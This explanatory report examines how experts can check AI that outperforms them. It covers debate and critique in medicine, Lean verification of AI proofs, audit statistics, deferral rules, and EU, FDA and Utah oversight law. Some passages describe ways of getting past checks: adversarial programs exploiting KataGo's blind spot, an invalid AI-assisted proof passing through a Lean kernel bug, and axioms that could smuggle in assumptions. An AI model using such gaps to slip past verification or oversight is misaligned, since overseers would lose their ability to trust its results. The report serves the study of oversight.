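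Some evidence suggests that AI critique can help medical experts. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models reviewed cancer guidelines and flagged errors that human reviewers had missed, including invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stages. They did this only when told to act as auditors. When asked to update a guideline, they tended to copy existing errors. The paper recommends that experts write the guidelines and models check them, which is the reverse of having a doctor check the AI.

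A critic or debater usually supports its case with evidence, which can persuade doctors of wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

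Citations were associated with about twice as many good changes of mind and eight times as many bad ones. The cited advice may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole effect. But the result is a warning for debate, which relies on evidence favouring the side that is right. A doctor would have to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim, just as the successful AI judges traced the critic's examples.

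Other medical projects use related methods for different purposes. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, an AI grader that learns to score clinical reasoning as a particular panel of physicians would. It can apply the panel's judgement to many more cases, but has no obvious way to detect errors that the whole panel would make. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace in which clinicians can inspect and intervene in a debate between AI agents about a rare disease. A clinical trial of debate would need a similar workspace.

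### Disputes about what an image shows

Suppose the two models disagree about the breathless man's X-ray. One attributes a pale patch at the base of the lung to infection, and the other to tissue damage from a clot. They can point the doctor to the patch and describe its edges, but she still has to see whether it looks like infection or clot damage.

Research on images hardly tests whether AI can help an expert judge a more capable AI. The original debate proposal included experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues later used college-level questions with pictures that the judge could see, and found that debate had no significant advantage over the judge answering alone. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so we can learn little from the experiment about weaker judges.

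In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two models that could see an image debated before a judge that could not. They debated only questions they disagreed on. The strongest of the four models tested was right on 55.0% of its disputed questions, while the blind judge was right on 59.9% after questioning a single model and 60.5% after a debate. The weakest model was right on 30.7%, and the judge on 46.5% after questioning a single model and 59.3% after a debate. Debate therefore helped most when one of the models was weak, and added little to the strongest one. The questions came from general collections, and no clinician took part.

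*Dialectic-Med* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical images. One AI agent proposes a diagnosis, an opponent looks for visual evidence against it, and the first agent revises its answer if that evidence is strong. This could improve the diagnosis before a doctor sees it, but it doesn't make her better at judging the image.

A British screening study by Warren and colleagues gives a more direct reason for doubt. The arbitrating readers cleared some women even though the AI had marked a cancer in the right place. An argument about the shape of the marked area might have changed some of those decisions, but it might also have led the readers to recall more healthy women.

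Debate should help more when it turns a disagreement about how the X-ray looks into something the doctor can check another way. One model could point out that the patch was already on last year's X-ray, that the calf is swollen, or that a CT scan of the lung's arteries would distinguish a clot from an infection. She could then order the scan without deciding which model had read the X-ray correctly.

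## How do mathematicians and other experts check work beyond their own ability?

A doctor can settle a disputed X-ray by ordering a CT scan, and mathematicians have a check that requires even less of them. If an AI writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program can confirm every step without the mathematician having to follow any of them.

### Seventeen million lines

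On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines. Reading the code at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months, but the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

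In a formal proof, each step must follow from definitions, rules of logic or theorems that have already been checked. Suppose a proof uses the theorem that every multiple of four is even to conclude that 12 is even. In the proof assistant Lean, a part called the kernel checks that the theorem has already passed, that the proof has shown 12 to be a multiple of four, and that "even" has the same definition throughout. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that every proof must pass. It can be small because checking a proof doesn't require finding it or knowing why anyone would try a particular step.

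*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) sets out four checks:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
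4. The proof is valid. The kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check used an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

Someone also has to check the proof for extra assumptions. Lean lets an author declare a new axiom, and its kernel accepts whatever follows from that axiom, so a proof could pass by assuming its hardest step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

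On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran on it accepted it.

### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

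A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it unprovable, which would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. For example, if a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, any theorem about all such objects is trivially true, and the proof assistant's kernel will accept it.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already defined the zeta function. It is larger for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom Math had its AI agents prove the theorem in Lean in October. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The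 best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded.

"Checked in Lean" can also mean that less was checked than a reader assumes. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader has to compare the code with the paper to find out.

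### A bug in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. De Moura, who created Lean, reports that his team posted a fix an hour after someone isolated the kernel bug.

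Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that won't start when you need it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This answers Paulson fairly well, although the errors came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof submitted in earnest.

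Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Mathematicians still have to trust a small set of programs, but the set is the same for every theorem, and trusting it doesn't require knowing more number theory than Claude.

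### What the kernel doesn't explain

A mathematician could learn that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but warn that determining ever faster whether statements are true or false could harm the field if nobody isolates the new ideas and teaches them to students.

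In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding has always changed. He points out that no individual could fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof.

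Rubinstein is using three AI systems to write a guide to the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

An explanation in words also needs checking. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the written version of OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the Lean code. The Lean proof can still be valid, but someone who studies the written version may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

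### Cryptography: true theorems with uncertain consequences

Cryptographers faced a different problem on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published an internal Claude model's new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs, but the check couldn't show whether the attack threatened codes in use.

A panel of cryptographers had two weeks to study the results before publishing the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The results describe an attack on lattices built from *k* structured components, each of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, a quantum computer could solve certain problems on these lattices in *n*^O(log *n*) steps, a number that grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible.

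The O in that formula leaves a constant unspecified, and the theorem is true whether or not that constant is small enough to make the attack practical. Suppose, to simplify, that the attack takes *n*^(*c* log₂ *n*) steps. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *n* = 256, so this comes to 2^(64*c*). If *c* were 1, the attack would need 2^64 steps, which a powerful enough machine might complete, but if *c* were 16, it would need 2^1,024, which no machine could.

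CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation than that and are already infeasible. The standards also gain security by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so a speed-up that appears as *n* grows doesn't apply to them directly. Even in this part of the review, the panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs.

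CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older codes with far fewer resources. But it expects the attack to improve soon and wants standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. Other cryptographers could reasonably disagree with these judgements about future research.

Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. This claim is harder to check than the attack itself, just as a mammogram marked clear is harder to check than one with a marked lump. Failing to find an attack is evidence of safety only if the search was thorough. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

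Sometimes outsiders cannot check a result because its details are unpublished. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and have not published the details.

### Physics: when the answer key is wrong

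Theoretical physicists seldom have a formal proof that a computer can check, but they can redo a calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) contains 50 research problems whose solutions nobody had published, so that no model could have memorised them. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. The AI agents could search the literature and write programs, and the test graded only their final answers.

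GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the model scored nearly 90% when the full set was first ready. Its work then exposed errors in the human solutions, which showed that several answers the graders had marked wrong were right. If these corrections explain the whole rise to 98%, four or five of the 50 expert solutions were wrong.

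This check depends much more on the physicist's skill than a Lean check does. She has to understand both calculations well enough to find where they diverge and decide which one is wrong. That is still easier than solving the problem, because she knows from the disagreement that there is an error to find.

Physicists have found the same fault in other tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six sets of physics problems and found that errors in the problems or their reference solutions accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. Many of the models' solutions that had been marked wrong were correct.

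Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

Real research problems have no answer key to check against. The same paper reports that the kind of AI agent that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures made considerably less progress on open physics problems. One possible reason is that an agent working in Lean gets an error as soon as a step fails, whereas an agent doing physics may build on a mistake.

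### Go: superhuman on average

A Go player can't redo a strong program's reasoning, because the program judges moves better than she does. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some professional commentators at first thought one of its best moves was a mistake. But anyone can see who won a game. Go programs had been far above human level by that measure for years when researchers found a way to beat them.

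In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at ordinary Go. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

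People could learn the trick. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Even a moderately experienced player would see that the ring of stones was in danger.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024, members of the same research group tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The defences worked against some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91% of games against the version trained on the added positions. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

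KataGo's rating was accurate for the games that produced it. Strong players rarely build large rings, so thousands of ordinary games would not have revealed this weakness. A medical AI's average accuracy likewise describes the kinds of patients in the test, and can hide a serious weakness on images unlike theirs. The attackers' win rates are a poor guide to how often a medical AI will fail, because patients don't search for the software's weak spots. But the attacks do show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make errors that an amateur would recognise. An amateur supervising KataGo could have saved the ring, but only if she had also known not to overrule good moves that looked strange to her.

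### What a diagnosis lacks

The kernel needs an exact statement, fixed rules and a complete list of assumptions. The breathless man's diagnosis doesn't fully meet any of these requirements. "Chest infection" covers several illnesses without sharp boundaries between them. Fever and a patch on the X-ray usually indicate one, but no rule makes that conclusion certain. Nobody can list everything about him that might matter.

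The missing list is the hardest of these problems to fix. A valid proof stays valid whatever mathematicians discover later, but one new fact, such as the swollen calf, can overturn a diagnosis. Even if an AI wrote its medical reasoning in a formal language, a checker could confirm only that the conclusion followed from the given facts. To find out whether the man has a clot, someone still has to scan his lungs, and a radiologist or another AI has to read the scan.

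## What could replace expert review of every case, and does the law allow it?

No program can check the breathless man's diagnosis the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, but a hospital could still let an AI decide most cases without a doctor reviewing each one. The hospital would monitor the AI's overall performance by auditing a sample of its decisions and testing the software after each update, and would stop using it if the results got worse.

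Gaube and colleagues illustrate such an arrangement with software that checks head scans for bleeding. Radiologists and emergency doctors use the software on individual patients, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy. The hospital has to give these supervisors time to do this and a way to hear from the doctors who use the software every day.

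### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose a hospital audits *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean audit is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if an audit of 300 cases is clean, the error rate is probably below 1%.

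For missed cancers, only women who have cancer count towards *n*. To show that an AI misses fewer than 5% of cancers, a hospital needs about 60 cancers, none of which the AI missed. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that takes about 10,000 screens, plus enough follow-up time to find out which women had cancer.

A rule that allows no misses will also reject good software. The last column here shows how often an AI that truly misses only 2% of cancers would pass:

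| Misses allowed | Cancers needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Screens needed | Chance that the 2% AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 15,500 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 20,700 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 25,500 | 63% |

A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need two and a half years to reach the last row, and the developer would probably have updated the software by then. Screening software also tends to miss more than 2% of cancers. If an AI missed 6 of a hospital's 60 cancers, its true miss rate could be from about 4% to 21%.

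Rare errors are even harder to find. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists in the control group found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 exams that the software would have tagged normal. At that rate, a hospital that audited 1,000 such exams would have about an 80% chance of finding no cancer. If it found none, it could conclude only that the rate was probably below 30 per 10,000, 13 times the German figure.

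A random audit can easily miss a rare error, even a severe one. If a hospital handles 100,000 cases each year, a fault that affects one case in 10,000 would harm ten patients. Auditing 1,000 of those cases at random would have less than a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

The auditor makes errors too. As the opening example showed, when a radiologist rereads cleared mammograms, nearly all the cancers she suspects will be false alarms. The hospital would need further tests or later follow-up to learn which were real. A screening programme with access to a cancer registry can count every interval cancer instead of rereading mammograms, but the results come years later.

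Auditors can find more errors by checking cases that are more likely to contain them, such as those where a second company's software disagrees with the first. They also need a random sample, because errors that both programs make would never appear among the disagreements, and the error rate in a selected sample is not the rate among all patients.

### Testing for change

A hospital can assemble a private test set of old mammograms with known outcomes and run every new version of the software on it before patients depend on that version. Its archive already contains the 60 cancers that would otherwise take 10,000 new screens to find.

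Running the old and new versions on the same images also reveals small changes. Suppose the old version finds 180 of 200 past cancers and the new one finds 182. The new version could have found eight cancers that the old one missed, but missed six that the old one found. A radiologist can look at those six, and if they all appear as calcifications, the hospital has a good reason to delay the update. The hospital must keep the images from the developer, who could otherwise train the software on them. The set also contains mostly cancers that someone eventually found, so it is a poor test for the kind that everyone overlooks.

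A new scanner is a different problem because the archive has no images from it. The hospital can at least track how often the software flags an exam, which requires no follow-up. If the software normally flags 10% of exams, a week with 1,000 exams should produce about 100 flags, and the number will rarely fall outside 70 to 130 by chance. A jump to 160 after a scanner change would be obvious within a week. But if the software started missing one more of the six cancers in those 1,000 exams, the number of flags would fall only from 100 to 99.

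Averages can also hide poor results in one group of patients. If a group makes up 5% of the women screened and has the same cancer rate as the rest, a programme needs 200,000 screens to include 60 of that group's cancers. Few hospitals could reach that number alone, so most would have to pool their records and break them down by age, ethnicity, breast density and scanner.

None of this protects patients unless someone can suspend the software. The hospital should decide in advance who has that power and which results would trigger it, because it is tempting to explain away a bad month. It also needs enough radiologists to take over. The AI procedure in the MASAI trial cut readings by 44%, so a programme that switched the AI off would need nearly 80% more readings from the next day. If it had already cut its staff to match the lighter workload, it would have little practical ability to suspend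 the AI.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide who reads

A deferral rule usually gives a case to a human when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. To set that threshold, a hospital takes past cases with known outcomes, groups them by the AI's confidence, and compares the AI with its doctors in each group. This invented example covers 1,000 cases:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Doctor right | Who should decide |
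|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 693 | 672 | AI |
| Medium | 200 | 180 | 182 | Doctor |
| Low | 100 | 70 | 80 | Doctor |
| Total | 1,000 | 943 | 934 | |

The rule gets 955 cases right, more than either the AI or the doctor alone, and the doctor reads only 300 cases. She is less accurate than the AI overall, but the rule uses her only where she is at least slightly better. However, nobody checks the seven errors the AI makes with high confidence. The threshold also has to change when the AI improves. If the AI got three more cases right in the medium group, it would be the better choice there.

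In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC, a system that learns such a rule. For each past case it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome, so a hospital can use it with commercial software whose workings are secret. They tested it by simulation on past British mammograms, so no clinician worked under the rule. Compared with double reading, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' reading by about two thirds.

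Verboom and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in 2025 on 41,469 Dutch screening exams from 2003 to 2018. They measured the AI's uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability *p* is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

Entropy is highest when the AI puts the chance of cancer at 50% and falls towards zero as the AI becomes sure either way. When entropy was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The best version of the rule used the AI's average probability for the most suspicious region.

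The researchers chose the threshold on half of the women and tested it on the other half, to guard against a cutoff that happened to suit one set of cases. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of exams, a 38% cut in workload. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and both methods found 6.6 cancers per 1,000. Allegretto reports that, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the AI's accuracy was 0.96 on exams where its uncertainty was low and 0.87 on the rest.

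The rule would have missed cancer in one 52-year-old woman, because the AI was confident enough to decide alone and would have cleared her. The first radiologist had also cleared her, but the second had not, and arbitration led to a recall and a diagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Hers was the only screen-detected cancer the rule would have missed in this way, but the whole dataset contained just 34 interval cancers, too few to show whether the rule would change their number. Verboom's team plans a prospective study.

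Deferral works only if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident. That was true of this mammography software but not of AMIE, Google's interviewing system, in the Boston clinic. It also helps if doctors do well on the cases they receive, but the Dutch radiologists made more mistakes on exams where the AI was uncertain. A tired radiologist who reads only such exams might do worse than the historical figures suggest.

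### Separate jobs for AI and radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the physician Eric Topol think hospitals should stop asking AI and radiologists to do the same job together. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He and Topol propose three ways to divide the work:

| Model | AI's job | Radiologist's job |
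|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the clinical background from the patient's record | Interprets the images |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up | Makes the initial diagnosis |
| Case allocation | Decides some cases alone | Decides others, alone or with AI |

A hospital could switch between these models. For example, a trauma centre might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight and use the doctor-first model when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. They also want a clinical certificate for AI systems, possibly from independent bodies, because the FDA's safety review doesn't cover how software fits into a hospital's routine.

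The proposal addresses a real problem, since radiologists are bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they assigned most chest X-rays to either the AI or a radiologist. But the first two models leave the radiologist to interpret the image. If the AI reads images better than the radiologist, these models avoid automation bias by giving up the AI's main advantage.

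Separation can also move the problem to an earlier step. If software summarises the breathless man's record and omits his swollen calf, the radiologist will interpret his X-ray without a fact that might have changed her conclusion. She may trust a summary more readily than a diagnosis because summarising looks like clerical work. Case allocation does use the AI's skill at reading, but it depends on a deferral rule and will misdirect the kinds of cases that rule misjudges.

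The screening evidence against collaboration is also weaker than Rajpurkar and Topol suggest. Radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's risk scores while they read, and they found more cancers than double reading did, with almost the same specificity. Nobody has compared that procedure with a strict separation of roles. Rajpurkar and Topol's case is stronger for tasks where trials have found that experts working with AI do worse than the AI alone.

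### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most medical AI is high-risk because European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

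The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. It also requires companies to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the output too readily.

Article 14 does not explicitly require a doctor to review every medical decision. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border control. It has no similar rule for medicine, which suggests that a hospital may let software decide routine cases if people can monitor it and intervene. No court has yet tested that interpretation.

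The duty is also not yet in force. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change to their design |
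| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Vara's software for clearing mammograms, which received its European certificate in September 2026, could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 until a major redesign. Under the rule in the last row, Article 14 may apply to public hospitals sooner if the law counts them as public authorities.

Medical devices could still be exempted from much of the Act. The European Commission (2025) has proposed simplifying device law and making it the main set of rules for these devices, with the Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament is due to vote on the simplification in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the member states must also agree.

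Even if Article 14 survives unchanged, it's unclear how anyone would prove compliance. A company that follows the official technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. But by October 2026, standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the radiologist has a button for rejecting the AI's answer. An experiment could insert wrong answers and count how many she rejects. The mammography studies suggest that a hospital could pass the checklist but do badly in the experiment.

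The clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on companies and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the duty to enable awareness hard to enforce. A company's manual can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many mammograms they read in an hour. Awareness may not help much either, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

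### What the FDA allows

In April 2018, the US FDA authorised a diagnostic AI that does not need a clinician to interpret the images. The software, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in 12 months.

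The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. A specialist reading centre produced the answer key using more extensive images than the software received, so the AI could in principle outperform a doctor who saw only the software's images.

The software is authorised to answer only one question, and only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. An eye specialist examines everyone with a positive result, and annual testing provides another chance to find disease the software missed. These limits make the test much easier to supervise by its track record than a chatbot that can discuss any symptom. Medicare also pays for autonomous readings of such photographs, but not for autonomous readings of radiology studies.

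The FDA treats software that advises a doctor differently. Under a law passed in 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, such software is not a medical device at all if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
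4. The professional can independently review the basis for its advice and does not have to rely mainly on it.

Software that marks mammograms fails the first condition, so it needs the FDA's permission even if a radiologist checks every mark. A program that reads a written record and suggests diagnoses can reach hospitals without FDA review if it meets all four conditions. Guidance from January 2026 loosened the rules a little further. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt.

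The fourth condition lets a doctor's review take the place of the regulator's. This made sense when the software was a list of drug interactions that any doctor could look up. It makes less sense for a model that outperforms the doctor, because she can read its reasons and not notice that they are wrong. In a trial described earlier, citations made physicians far more likely to accept a language model's wrong advice.

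Developers of authorised devices can also agree some future updates with the FDA in advance. They submit a plan that describes the changes and how they will test them, and if they follow it, these updates need no new application. A hospital may therefore receive a different version of the software without another review by the regulator, which is another reason to keep a private test set.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

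Utah is trying to reduce human review in stages. In January 2026, the state's AI policy office approved a 12-month pilot in which software from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The program covers 192 medicines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The software cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

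State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

A licensed physician must review Doctronic's first 250 requests before any prescription goes ahead, according to Drug Topics (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce gives fuller rules for a second company, Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines:

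| Stage | Physician's review | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | More than 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards | More than 99% |
| Later requests | Random sample each month | Not stated |

Legion's software must also pass a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. Legion's monthly reports to the state include the number of renewals accepted and denied.

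Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3.7%. The second stage allows nine in 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%. These bounds may be acceptable for disputes about paperwork, but not for dangerous renewals. An error that occurs once in 2,000 requests has a better than even chance of not appearing in the first 1,250.

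Doctronic's early results are less impressive than its publicity. At launch, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 99% and 91% figures measure different things, and the sample was small. Still, 91% would fall well short of the standard the state has set for Legion.

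It isn't clear who was right in the other 9%. If the physicians were right, the AI acting alone would have wrongly approved about one renewal in 11, but if the AI was right, the physicians held up valid prescriptions. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

Agreement between the physician and the AI can conceal errors too. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in an April letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, warned that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A physician who reviews the same information as the AI could approve all of those renewals. Doctronic must share performance records with the board, including patients' satisfaction and the time each renewal takes, but neither measure shows whether the patient should still be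 taking the drug.

The state declined to suspend the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to News From The States, although outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and compared this with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, but a busy clinician's habits are a low standard for software that could handle far more patients.

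Reducing review in stages is sensible because it makes the AI's autonomy depend on its results. The weakness is that success is measured by agreement with physicians, which is a reasonable test only while the physicians are more accurate. An AI that surpassed them would start to fail it. Utah could also track patient outcomes, such as hospital admissions for side effects, and compare them with outcomes for patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

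### Can a less accurate reviewer meet a duty of review?

If the law only requires a qualified person to sign, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can comply. Article 14 requires more than a signature, because oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an expert who overruled a better AI at every disagreement lost 100 correct decisions, so she would have made patients less safe even though she met the signing requirement.

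Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can work. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects the errors and leaves the right answers alone, so that the two together do better than either alone. A radiologist who reads less accurately than the AI can still manage a handover, for instance when a patient moves and blurs the image. She can also detect some errors, especially if she has facts that the AI lacks. Synergy is much harder, because she has to know when she is right and the AI is wrong.

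Trials suggest that many doctors couldn't meet a legal requirement for synergy in every case. Such a requirement would also risk creating what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm without being able to prevent it. Putting the duty on the hospital would be more realistic, because it can audit outcomes, test updates and suspend the software even if none of its doctors reads as well as the AI.

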